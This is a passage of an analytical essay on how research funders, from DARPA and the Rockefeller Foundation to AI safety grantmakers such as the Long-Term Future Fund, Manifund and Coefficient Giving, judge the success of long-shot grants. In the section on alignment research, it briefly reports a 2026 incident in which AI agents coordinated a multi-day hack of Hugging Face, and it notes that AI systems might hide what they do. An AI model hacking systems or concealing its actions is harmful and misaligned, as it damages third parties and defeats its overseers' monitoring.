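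Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by comparing whole fields, for instance by counting new clinical trials for a disease that received extra research money and for similar diseases that didn't. Studies that look beyond the grantees can find large effects. Azoulay and Li cite research in which each dollar of NIH funding led to about two dollars in private-sector benefits. But a funder supports far fewer fields than projects, so evaluators have fewer cases to compare, and one enormous success can change the result.

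## What famous successes can and cannot show

Most comparisons of funded and unfunded projects contain too few hits to be very useful, so funders of long shots usually defend themselves by citing famous successes. Coefficient Giving cites three from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, the large rise in harvests in poor countries from the 1960s. Katharine McCormick, an American heiress, paid for the research behind the contraceptive pill. The March of Dimes, a charity, backed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Coefficient Giving argues that even a portfolio with many failures and just one of these successes would probably have done a lot of good per dollar.

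Government agencies use the same defence. DARPA has published a list of its "seminal contributions to national security", in which it credits its early investments with decades of military breakthroughs.

Lists of famous successes leave out the failures and rarely mention the other people who deserve credit. How much these omissions matter depends on what someone wants the list to prove.

### When one hit is enough

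A single hit justifies a whole portfolio if:

V × s > C × r + H

V is the value of the hit, and s is the share of that value that would not exist without the funder. C is everything the funder spent, including on failures, and r is the good each dollar would have done elsewhere. H is any harm the other grants did.

Suppose a funder spends $100 million, and one of its grants leads to a hit worth $2 billion. The table shows how much of the hit the funder must have caused for the portfolio to be worthwhile:

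| Assumption | Share needed |
|---|---|
| A dollar spent elsewhere does $1 of good | 5% |
| A dollar spent elsewhere does $3 of good | 15% |
| The same, and other grants did $100 million of harm | 20% |

The formula doesn't include the number of failures. A funder could defend its record well by publishing one enormous hit, its total spending and a fair estimate of s, but funders usually publish only the hit.

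Even a complete defence of one funder doesn't show that backing long shots is a good strategy. Suppose 100 foundations each spend $100 million in the same way, and one of them gets the $2 billion hit by luck. That foundation gets back 20 times what it spent, and historians will write about it, but the 100 together spend $10 billion and get back $2 billion. Wildeford's abandoned study would have avoided this problem, because he wanted to pick foundations by size rather than by their hits.

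Shared credit causes a different problem, because the shares that funders can honestly claim need not add up to 100%. Suppose three funders each spend $40 million on a project worth $90 million, and it would have failed if any one of them had pulled out. Each can truthfully say that its $40 million made a $90 million difference, but together they spent $120 million, so the project lost $30 million. If instead either of two funders would have paid for the whole project alone, neither made any difference by itself, even though the project needed one of them.

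### DARPA's selected histories

DARPA commissioned a three-volume history of its work, *DARPA Technical Accomplishments*, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre. The second volume contains 21 project histories, from the Arecibo radio telescope to stealth aircraft and the Ada programming language. Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman (1991) chose projects that had "important outputs" and left enough records to study.

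That is a sensible way to choose projects for tracing what DARPA's successes led to. But Van Atta and his colleagues also wanted lessons that would improve the agency's chances in future, and for that they needed to study failures too. One of their successes was SIMNET, a network of simulators in which tank crews could fight the same battle from different places. They observed that it met a recognised need, had realistic objectives and reliable support from its users, and employed resourceful people. All of this may have helped. But suppose that 18 of the 21 projects, or 86%, had resourceful people. If 86% of DARPA's failed projects had them too, a program manager could not predict which projects will succeed by checking whether they have resourceful people.

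*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001), a later study that DARPA also paid for, had the same problem. It concluded that success depended heavily on a committed team of program managers and military staff who would champion the product. But Richardson acknowledged in a footnote that the study hadn't tried to document all the failed transitions, so it couldn't determine how much any factor had mattered.

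### Eighteen programs from 1991

Richardson's study of DARPA is unusually useful because it both lists 124 unclassified products that reached the military over 40 years and follows each new program the agency began in fiscal 1991, whether it succeeded or not.

| | Forty-year list | 1991 programs |
|---|---|---|
| How Richardson chose them | Known transitions | New programs begun that year |
| Number | 124 | 18 |
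| Transitions | 124 | 12 |
| Products rated "disruptive" | 6 | 0 |

The list averages about three transitions a year, although the study gives 1.6, which must be a mistake. Neither figure is a success rate, because nobody knew how many programs DARPA had run. The 1991 group had a success rate of 67%. Richardson had expected about 25%, based partly on how often companies' development projects reach the market.

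The difference has several possible explanations. Nine of the 18 programs either aimed to put existing technology into military systems or shared costs with industry, and seven of those succeeded, compared with five of the other nine. Chance matters too, since with only 18 programs the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 84%. Richardson also searched harder for results from 1991 than from other years. The study's earlier list of transitions from the 1990s included only half of the successes this search found, so lists of successes can leave out many successes as well as the failures.

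The definition of success was also generous. A product counted if a major development program had adopted it, even if no soldier had used it yet. Richardson rated each product's impact as "significant", "very significant" or "disruptive", and "significant" meant only that a program had adopted the product. Eight of the 12 successes got that lowest rating and none got the highest. The 67% therefore shows that DARPA was good at getting its products adopted, but it is weak evidence of how often those products had a major impact.

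The six disruptive products on the 40-year list were the internet, stealth, phased-array radar, the computer workstation, SIMNET and a long-range artillery missile called ATACMS. If DARPA starts something of this kind about six times in 40 years, a given year's new programs have only about a 14% chance of including one. Following a single year's programs was the right way to find DARPA's ordinary success rate, but it would probably miss successes this rare.

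Three of the six programs from 1991 that failed to transition had no clear objective, no plan for handing over the result and little interest from the armed forces. Another succeeded technically, cutting the price of the diamond used to draw heat out of electronics from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. But the armed forces would have had to redesign their existing equipment to use it, and overheating wasn't a serious enough problem to justify the cost.

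Even a failure can be hard to classify. In the 1970s a DARPA contractor designed a rocket belt that would let a soldier fly. The Army never used it, but its very efficient engine ended up in the Tomahawk cruise missile. An evaluator who stopped evaluating the project when the rocket belt failed would have missed the engine's later use.

### What GAO couldn't count

Richardson recommended that DARPA keep better records of its transitions, and thought that the high turnover of program managers had left the agency with a poor memory of its successes and failures. The study also suggested that DARPA might have a reason for keeping poor records, because Congress had misunderstood such numbers in the past. Russell made much the same point about agencies that avoid recording their failures.

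In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find out how often DARPA's programs reached users. It looked at the 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. GAO couldn't report a reliable rate because it found that DARPA defined and assessed transitions to users inconsistently. Even a reliable rate would have overstated DARPA's success, because it would have left out the programs that DARPA didn't complete successfully.

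GAO then studied ten programs, which it picked at random. This avoided the bias in the Institute for Defense Analyses' histories, though ten cases can only suggest what matters. Four factors seemed to help:

- The armed forces or companies wanted the planned technology.
- The program belonged to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest.
- DARPA worked closely with the people who might take the technology over.
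- The program met clearly defined technical goals.

GAO thought the first two mattered most. They are also the most useful to a funder, because they were generally visible when a program began, while the last two appeared only once it was under way.

A funder of long shots should still be careful about choosing projects by demand. Strong demand makes a transition more likely, but the most important technologies may be ones nobody has asked for yet. Richardson points out that neither the public nor the military had imagined the internet when work on the ARPANET began. In a separate review, GAO found that Defense Department programs for moving technology to users reported an average transition rate of over 70%. Those programs mostly choose technology that is already fairly mature. DARPA could probably raise its own rate by doing the same, but it would then lose most of its chances of a hit.

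GAO recommended that DARPA regularly assess how each program's results would reach users, train its managers better for that task, and share more technical data from finished programs. The Defense Department replied that DARPA already discussed the transition to users throughout a program, and that one of its offices recorded the final result. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as "not implemented".

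### Who deserves credit for the internet?

In 1969 DARPA connected four computers to form the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. The ARPANET used packet switching, which cuts a message into small blocks, sends them separately and reassembles them at the other end. Two researchers outside DARPA had each come up with this method earlier in the 1960s: Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation, working for the US Air Force, and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

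DARPA did pay to build the first large network of this kind. In the 1970s it also funded Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn's work on the rules that let separate networks exchange data. The National Science Foundation then connected far more universities in the 1980s. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and companies brought the internet to the general public.

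There is no correct way to decide whether DARPA should get most of the credit for the internet or a tenth of it, because nearly all of the contributions to it were necessary. Richardson didn't try to divide the credit, and counted a product if DARPA's part in it had been "substantial". It is better to ask what would have happened without DARPA, though this also proved hard in the study. The internet might have arrived a little later, or people might have rented time on a few huge national computers instead.

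Paul Baran and Donald Davies invented packet switching independently, so the idea would have survived without DARPA. But AT&T had shown no interest in building Baran's network, and nobody gave Davies the money for a national one. A funder of long shots can help inventors who have a good idea but no backer, so DARPA probably did speed up the development of these networks.

The speed-up wouldn't have to be large to justify the agency's spending. DARPA had spent about $60 billion by 2001, in that year's dollars. If the internet is worth $60 billion a year to the world, bringing it forward by one year would cover all of that spending. If it is worth $600 billion a year, about five weeks would be enough. These figures aren't adjusted for the decades between the spending and most of the benefit. The benefit is also hard to measure. Richardson cites almost $26 billion of internet retail sales in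 one year, but shoppers would have bought many of the same things in ordinary stores. Still, the internet alone probably justifies what DARPA spent in its first 40 years.

DARPA's managers built the ARPANET mainly so that researchers could share computers, which were then scarce and expensive. A reviewer in 1969 could have called it a good bet for that reason, but could hardly have included online shopping in its expected value. The network's later success doesn't show that the managers foresaw it.

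A funder's credit for a success is a little easier to judge when someone had to overrule an opponent. The US Army had turned down the AR-15, a light rifle from a private company, in favour of a heavier one. DARPA bought 1,000 AR-15s for about $500,000 and tested them in Vietnam. The Defense Department then adopted the rifle as the M-16 and later spent $2 billion to $3 billion on it. DARPA didn't design the rifle or pay for most of those bought, and the Secretary of Defense had to intervene before the Army gave way. But because the Army had already rejected the rifle, DARPA's test may well have changed the decision.

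### Twenty years back or fifty?

The history of the ARPANET could start well before Baran and Davies, with the invention of the transistor or the physics that made it possible. Two American studies in the 1960s also required a choice about how far back to look, and they reached opposite conclusions about the value of basic science.

The Defense Department's Project Hindsight started with 20 weapons systems, such as missiles and torpedoes, and looked for the advances that had made them better than their predecessors. In the journal Science in 1967, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported 710 key events, of which they classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% of all the events came from undirected science, meaning research with no practical purpose.

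The National Science Foundation, which mostly funds basic research, sponsored *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually called TRACES. It followed five innovations back to their origins, including the video recorder, the electron microscope and the contraceptive pill. About 70% of the key events were research that scientists had done for its own sake.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
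|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Starting point | 20 weapons systems | Five civilian innovations |
| How far back it looked | About 20 years | About 50 years |
| Key events from undirected research | 0.3% | 70% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how many years back each study looked. In TRACES, undirected research was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation, and about 90% of it was complete ten years before. A study that looked back only 20 years would have missed a lot of it. Sherwin and Isenson knew they had left out older science, and acknowledged that modern weapons depended on theories such as classical mechanics and electromagnetism. The difference in years may not explain everything, because the two studies also examined different kinds of technology and defined an event differently, and each sponsor got the answer that suited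 it.

Neither study can show how often basic research contributes to an innovation, because both started with successes and worked backwards. If ten pieces of basic research contributed to an innovation, its history would look the same whether funders had supported 20 pieces or 20,000. To learn the odds, someone would have to start with a set of research projects and follow them forwards, as Richardson did with the programs from 1991.

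### Philanthropy's famous hits

The Green Revolution is probably the best example of one success making up for many failures. Coefficient Giving repeats the common claim that it saved about a billion people from starvation. That number is very rough, and the Rockefeller Foundation shares the credit with many others. The foundation worked with the Mexican government, and the new wheat got its short, strong stems from a Japanese variety that a US government scientist had already been crossing with American varieties. India and Pakistan then had to import the seed and supply farmers with fertiliser and water.

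Suppose the Green Revolution did save a billion lives, and only 1% of them depended on the Rockefeller Foundation. That is still ten million lives. A donor who could otherwise save a life for $5,000 would have to spend $50 billion to do as much good, which is probably more than the foundation has ever spent. Even if the true number of lives were several times smaller, the Green Revolution could justify a very large number of failed projects.

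The contraceptive pill is a less clear case. McCormick began paying the biologist Gregory Pincus to work on it in 1953. Chemists at the drug company Syntex had made a suitable kind of synthetic hormone two years earlier, and TRACES found a long history of hormone research behind that. Drug companies were wary of contraception, so McCormick may have brought the pill forward by several years. But she paid a team to produce something specific, rather than spreading her money across many long shots in the hope that one would succeed. Her success is good evidence that a private donor can fund work that others won't, but weaker evidence that funders should accept a high rate of failure.

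Coefficient Giving's own examples are more recent. In 2017 it made the first of several large grants to David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which wanted to use machine learning to design proteins. The laboratory later produced tools that many biologists now use, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Coefficient Giving says the tools helped him win, and they may have, but the Nobel committee gave particular prominence to a new protein that his group had designed in 2003. Baker had also been an HHMI investigator since 2000, so HHMI can count the same prize among its successes.

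Coefficient Giving was also the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for rules that make it easier to build homes. Earlier attempts at reform had repeatedly failed. The movement has since won important changes, including California's SB 79 law and New York's largest zoning reform in 60 years. Its goal is cheaper housing, which will take longer to appear and will depend on many other factors. Coefficient Giving has a stronger claim to credit here than in Baker's case because it was the first major funder.

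The third example shows how much can depend on s. Animal welfare groups persuaded over 200 American companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and the US Department of Agriculture estimated that this would affect about 225 million hens. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had provided most of the money for the campaigns, some $3 million, or just over one cent per hen. But Davis admitted in 2018 that "much or all of the success may have been inevitable" after a few early pledges, which companies had made before the funding began.

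If the grants were responsible for 10% of the result, they cost about 13 cents per hen, and at 1% they cost $1.33. Either might still be a bargain. If the campaigns would have won the pledges without the grants, the grants added nothing. Hens also benefit only if companies keep their pledges. Coefficient Giving's current list of hits includes the cage-free campaigns, with larger worldwide totals, but omits the possibility that they would have succeeded without the grants.

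Coefficient Giving's list of disappointments is honest but vague. Besides the gene-drive research and pandemic policy work described earlier, it says that many of its science projects finish without advancing their field much, while others stall or never finish. It doesn't say how many or how much they cost, so readers can't tell whether the three successes came from 30 comparable bets or 3,000.

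Critics of cautious funders also make their case with lists. Good Science Project has collected cases of important work that NIH turned down, including Katalin Karikó's early research on mRNA, which later contributed to COVID-19 vaccines. It also tells the story of Ed Boyden, an MIT scientist who invented a way to enlarge biological samples so that ordinary microscopes can see more detail. Nine of Boyden's first ten grant applications for the idea failed, and then Open Philanthropy gave him nearly $3 million. His story can be counted as a miss for the funders who said no and a hit for the one that said yes, but it doesn't show how the other strange ideas that each of them rejected or funded turned out.

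Anyone with enough grants to choose from can make a funder look brilliant or foolish by picking examples. Senator William Proxmire did the latter between 1975 and 1988, when he gave 168 "Golden Fleece Awards" to publicly funded research he thought ridiculous, such as a study of whether sunfish became more aggressive on tequila or on gin.

### Seventy-three small grants

A funder can avoid this by reporting on every grant. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs a small programme called ACX Grants, which gave away about $3 million in two rounds, in late 2021 and early 2024. In 2025 he asked all the grantees what had happened. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers 73 grants one by one, including those that failed.

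Seventeen of the 73 grantees sent no update. Silence was more common among grantees from the first round, where 13 of 40 didn't reply, than in the second, where four of 33 didn't. Silence doesn't always mean failure, since some said the request had gone to their spam folder. Alexander could also follow several of the projects through public websites. But if 20 of the 56 people who replied had succeeded, the success rate for the whole programme could be anywhere from 27% to 51%, depending on how many of the other 17 succeeded.

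The entries include many results that a list of successes would omit. Two grantees returned the money, one after finding that the research was harder than expected. A group that had designed an open-source COVID vaccine had mostly fizzled out, and Alexander thought he should have seen this coming. Another grantee wanted to change how the World Health Organization chooses flu strains for vaccines, but concluded after attending its meetings that this wasn't feasible.

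The programme also had successes. More than 11,000 health workers in Nigeria completed an online course on caring for newborns, and Alexander estimates that better care has saved between a few dozen and a few hundred lives. The largest commitment that a Turkish animal welfare group won from a fish producer covers over 30 million fish. Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, started with $20,000 from the programme. Its founders later created Manifund, the regranting organisation that now helps run ACX Grants.

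A funder who reports on every grant may still not know how much credit to take for a success. One grantee, Innovate Animal Ag, promotes machines that identify male chicks before they hatch, so that egg producers don't have to kill them. It cites outside estimates that its work brought the technology to the United States more than seven years early, which would spare over two billion chicks. But Open Philanthropy was already funding the group, and Alexander wonders whether his grant made much difference.

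It can also be hard to say what counts as a success. One grant supported a campaign in Seattle for approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival system on the same ballot, apparently to spoil the campaign, and the rival won. The grantee found it hard to guess whether the new system was better or worse than the old one. Alexander asks in the grant's entry whether it was a success at all, but in his closing summary he lists the new voting system among the programme's achievements.

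Alexander also tried to value the whole programme. He estimated that start-ups from the grants were worth about $50 million. An investor who had backed them at that stage would typically own a stake of about 5%, worth $2.5 million. Start-ups made up about a fifth of the grants, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they would be "worth" another $10 million. The total of $12.5 million is about four times what the programme cost.

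He calls this estimate a sanity check, and it shouldn't be used as more than that. Leaving out Manifold, which investors had valued at $22 million, would cut the total from $12.5 million to $7 million. More importantly, the estimate has the same flaw as Manifund's valuation of its Timaeus grant, because neither an investor's share nor a company's price measures how much good a grant caused.

Alexander also makes a version of the argument that one hit is enough. He thinks the achievements of one Australian lobbying group justify a substantial part of the cost of all the grants. But he worries that lobbyists may be better than scientists at sounding successful. He had heard from other grantmakers about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing harm by drawing attention away from more effective ones.

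He learned things from the failures that he could not have learned from a list of successes. When he liked an idea but couldn't see how it would lead to anything beyond an interesting first result, he was almost always right to doubt it. To his disappointment, people with strong credentials usually did better than enthusiastic amateurs, although Manifold was an exception. He also found that applicants who wrote well tended to be good bets. That may be true, but he judged many of the projects by the grantees' written updates, and people who write good applications probably write good updates too.

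## What happened when alignment grants were reviewed

Funders of alignment research have a harder time judging results than Scott Alexander did, because the disaster they want to prevent has never happened. He could ask his grantees how many health workers had finished a course or how many fish a pledge covered.

### Why alignment research is hard to score

Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%. This would be an extraordinary achievement, but nobody would notice it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 90% without the programme and 91% with it, so a safe outcome would raise the odds that the programme worked by only about 1% (0.91 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.01), and nobody can rerun history to get a second observation.

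Smaller failures do happen. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions one from 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reviewer could count such incidents, but the number will tend to rise as AI systems become more capable and more widely used, even if safety research is going well. A fall in the number could simply mean that the systems had become better at hiding what they do.

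Alignment research can also do harm by succeeding. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Companies later used the method to turn language models into popular chatbots. It made the models better at doing what people asked, but also much more profitable, which drew more money into building stronger ones. People who agree that the research was widely cited and adopted might still disagree about whether it was a hit or a disaster, depending on which of these effects they care about most.

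Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, ran into these problems when it assessed grantmakers that work on global catastrophic risks. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, notes that experts often disagree about whether a grant is good or bad, that direct feedback is hard to find, and that the field has no widely agreed measures. Managers of a single fund can disagree too. Caleb Parikh, then the only full-time employee of EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, commented on Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that quite a few grants seemed marginal to some managers and "pretty negative to others".

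At ARPA-E, directors could ignore one reviewer's low score because funding a battery that didn't work would lose only the grant money. In alignment, a lone low-scoring reviewer may be warning that the project will work and make things worse.

Reviewers have therefore mostly looked at things that are easier to see, such as whether a grantee delivered what it promised or whether the funder reasoned well.

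### Twenty-three grants from 2018 and 2019

In 2021, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* reviewed 23 grants, worth $803,650, that the fund had made in two rounds at least two years earlier. Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, aiming for "80% of value in 20% of the time". Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

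| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) met or beat expectations. If all six grants with unknown outcomes did too, the figure would be 74%. Sempere gives a success rate of 30% to 40%, which is closer to the successful grants' share of the money (41%) than to their share of all grants.

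The grants with unknown outcomes probably weren't all failures. Sempere at first tended to see a lack of information as a bad sign, but after following up on some grantees found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. One of the more useful findings was that grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better, but the search may have distorted this result. People with past work usually have more of a presence online, so a quick search is more likely to find their successes.

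A bigger problem is that the top category would include both a grant that did slightly better than expected and one that transformed the field, so the table can't show whether the fund had a hit. The expectations are also Sempere's reading of what each grant was for, not forecasts the fund had written down.

Sempere published the reasoning for only two of the grants, and neither paid for alignment research. One gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. His average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere acknowledged that it was still uncertain whether the videos would produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which is what matters. The other gave $50,000 to a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser said the grant kept it open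 until 2020, after which it covered its own costs. Sempere rated this grant "as successful as expected" and thought the case for its impact was about as strong as three years earlier, so a funder would learn that the project had survived but not whether it had been worth supporting.

Sempere found the overall result a little disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. There is no agreed failure rate for long shots, so someone else could conclude from the same table that the fund was taking too little risk.

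The review is now mostly of historical interest. According to Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, it made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020 and 263 worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. At that pace, Sempere's sample would cover about one month of grants. Most managers worked on the fund for only a few hours a week, and Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports on grants because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She saw a trade-off between contributing to public knowledge and making more good grants, and preferred to make more good grants.

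### A $100,000 video game

The fund still listed most of its grants in a public database. Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, searched it and found a July 2022 grant of $100,000 to Lone Pine Games. The company was supposed to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game except on EA Funds' website. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator that it had since abandoned.

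Nicolae doubted that the game would have been worthwhile even if it had been released, because Miles had already explained the problem in free videos. Nicolae also pointed out that $100,000 could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children, and thought donors expected the fund to analyse its grants as rigorously as GiveWell does.

The fund manager who had led the evaluation replied that the grant was "bad in-retrospect", that most early-stage ventures of this kind produce nothing, and that the fund probably wouldn't make the same grant again. He told donors not to expect anything like GiveWell's analysis from anyone working on the long-term future, because "such analysis does not exist".

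Both sides have a point, but they were partly arguing about different things. As far as anyone knows, no player ever saw the game, so its failure isn't evidence of whether games can teach people about AI safety. Commenters on *Review of Past Grants* also discussed an older game about an AI that makes paperclips, which drew more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One person who worked at the fund knew of nobody the game had persuaded to work on AI safety. Someone else knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Since people who knew the field disagreed about the value of a finished and famous game, they were unlikely to settle the value of an unfinished one.

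It is more useful to ask whether the grant was a sound decision in July 2022. Money for such projects was unusually plentiful then, partly because of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed a few months later. That is a fair reason to accept weaker proposals, but it doesn't explain why the fund didn't pay in stages. A small first payment for a playable prototype would have limited the loss. A member of the fund's staff agreed that staging might have been good here, but warned that settling on criteria could easily double the time it takes to evaluate an application. The staff member also believed that the company had put in the hours it promised.

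The grant is also a single example that a critic picked, and it was about 1% of what the fund gave away in the year to March 2023. Nicolae claimed to have found "numerous other cases, many even worse", but chose this one because it involved a company and not an individual. Without a list of the others, readers can't tell whether one grant in ten had similar problems or one in 200.

Nicolae mainly asked for a thorough evaluation of the fund's first seven years. One commenter recalled finding in 2022 that EA Funds had never published any assessment of its past grants, and was surprised to learn of Sempere's assessment. Parikh replied that the fund had commissioned some retrospective work but was unhappy with the results. Parikh suspected that better reviews should be a priority for the following six months. The manager who had backed the video game also wanted more public retrospectives, but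 said he lacked the time.

The Long-Term Future Fund also described its choices in *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a fictionalised list of projects it had narrowly accepted or rejected. The list shows donors what an extra dollar would pay for, but not what earlier grants achieved.

In 2026 the managers decided to close the fund. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* mentions no review of outcomes. It says other funders now do similar work and the managers have other valuable things to do. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor has a new name because the old fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". If so, a review of that record would be little help in judging the new fund, but it could still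 be useful to donors elsewhere, since some of the old managers will keep making grants through other organisations.

### Manifund's successes

Manifund claims to publish more detail about each grant than any other AI safety grantmaker, and it has reviewed its regrants twice. Richardson wrote the first review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, in 2025, shortly after joining Manifund, and called it "low-confidence hot takes". In it, Richardson praises the early support for Timaeus, $37,000 for the newsletter ChinaTalk, and $9,000 towards Gavin Leech's survey of AI safety research.

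The account of Leech's survey is the most informative because it includes the disappointments. The survey, published in December 2024, received about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the previous year's edition. Open Philanthropy decided not to pay for a polished version for policymakers, so it never appeared. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who had backed the survey, thought less of the grant than Richardson did. Richardson would still have endorsed the grant knowing all this, because newcomers and funders need an up-to-date guide to the field.

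ChinaTalk's results are easier to admire, but they are still outputs. Its audience on the newsletter platform Substack grew from 26,000 to 51,000, and it was ahead of most Western media in covering DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. Richardson doesn't show that anyone made a better decision about AI as a result.

The second review is part of Manifund's 2026 appeal for donations, where Manifund says a few successes can prove the value of its programme. Manifund describes six groups of successful regrants, which it chose partly by asking Claude Cowork, an AI tool, to rank its regrants in retrospect. Such a ranking probably favours projects whose success is easy to see, such as those that raised more money or became well known.

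The six cost about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million that Manifund has spent on regranting. If everything else achieved nothing, they would need to have done about seven times as much good as the same money would have done elsewhere to justify the whole $5.2 million. That seems possible. One regrantor spent $7,200 on five weeks of work by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Another regrantor gave $190,000 for a set of 3,600 questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. According to Manifund, it is now the standard test of hazardous knowledge for researchers who try to make AI models forget dangerous information, though its wide use doesn't show that models have become safer.

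But the calculation also assumes that the other 86% of the money did no harm. Suppose a dollar spent elsewhere does $1 of good, and the six successes did $10 of good per dollar, or $7.4 million in total. That is well above the programme's $5.2 million cost. But if the remaining $4.5 million did an average of 50 cents of harm per dollar, perhaps by speeding up dangerous capabilities, the net benefit falls to about $5.2 million and the programme only breaks even.

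AI safety experts disagree about which projects are harmful, so somebody also has to look at the rest of the portfolio. Manifund makes this possible by listing its regrants on a public dashboard.

### Judging the grantmaker's reasoning

Giving What We Can instead looked mostly at whether the grantmakers made decisions well. In 2023 it examined the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. It recommended both.

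According to Townsend, the researchers did not rely on Longview's past results because the fund was new and often supported projects that another funder would have paid for anyway. Instead, they read the reasoning behind a selection of grants and checked whether Longview had considered the arguments against each one, consulted experts and asked what would happen without its money.

Reviewers need to know the subject to do this kind of review. For one technical grant, the researchers looked for missing considerations and faulty inferences and found nothing significant, but they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises, and a well-argued case can still rest on a false premise. They had more success with an older grant to an organisation they knew. Longview had recorded forecasts for that grant but hadn't fully checked them, so the researchers compared them with public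 information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as expected.

Townsend acknowledges other limits to the evaluation. The team had about ten working days for each organisation, including planning and correspondence. It saw only part of the material on many grants, and only one grant that Longview had seriously considered and then rejected. The team also had a conflict of interest, because Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and written its public reports.

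Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* found that the Long-Term Future Fund had good applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but called for faster replies and better records of the fund's reasoning. Poor records make this kind of review harder, and would make a later review of the decisions harder still. The researchers found no clear reason to prefer either fund, so they split their own money for catastrophic risks equally between the two. Part of their case for both was that they knew of no clearly better alternative. That is useful to a donor who has already decided to give in this area, but it doesn't show that either fund's grants worked.

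Giving What We Can hasn't evaluated either fund again since. Its 2025 round covered two organisations in global health and wellbeing, and *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed both catastrophic-risk funds among the next priorities. The Long-Term Future Fund then announced its closure. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says that the 2023 verdict doesn't apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which launched in August 2026 with a new team. An evaluation will probably follow in early 2027, once the fund has made enough grants to review.

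### From $250,000 to $1 billion

Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety for longer than most funders and now spends far more than the others discussed here. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) argues that its early bets have compounded. The main example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The project grew into MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discloses that his wife recently joined the MATS staff.

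The growth is impressive, but the 80% doesn't show how many researchers MATS has added to the field. MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, so many alumni might have found jobs in the field anyway. If half would have, MATS added 30 researchers for every 100 alumni, or five if three-quarters would have. The letter doesn't report what happened to applicants who narrowly missed a place.

Other funders besides Coefficient Giving can also claim this success. Bergal lists both MATS and Manifold among the Long-Term Future Fund's "great" grants, and Manifold is also one of the best results of Scott Alexander's programme. Donors who compare several funders' lists may therefore count the same success two or three times. The timing of each grant matters too. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* argues that the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than an extra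 donation today.

The letter also says that many of the most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". If so, Coefficient Giving's staff couldn't easily tell future hits from their other small grants, which is consistent with the low resolution of their forecasts. In that case, backing many cheap projects was sensible. The letter doesn't say how many similar grants led nowhere.

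Coefficient Giving has since changed its strategy. It now wants to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction, and most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. The recipients are often much better established than MATS was in 2019. Redwood Research, for example, already had a strong record in AI safety research when staff recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Still, the success of small, speculative grants is only weak evidence that Coefficient Giving is good at making very large ones.

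Its commitments for technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and supporting people who might work on these problems) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. At $1 billion a year, it would commit as much money about every seven hours as Sempere reviewed in total.

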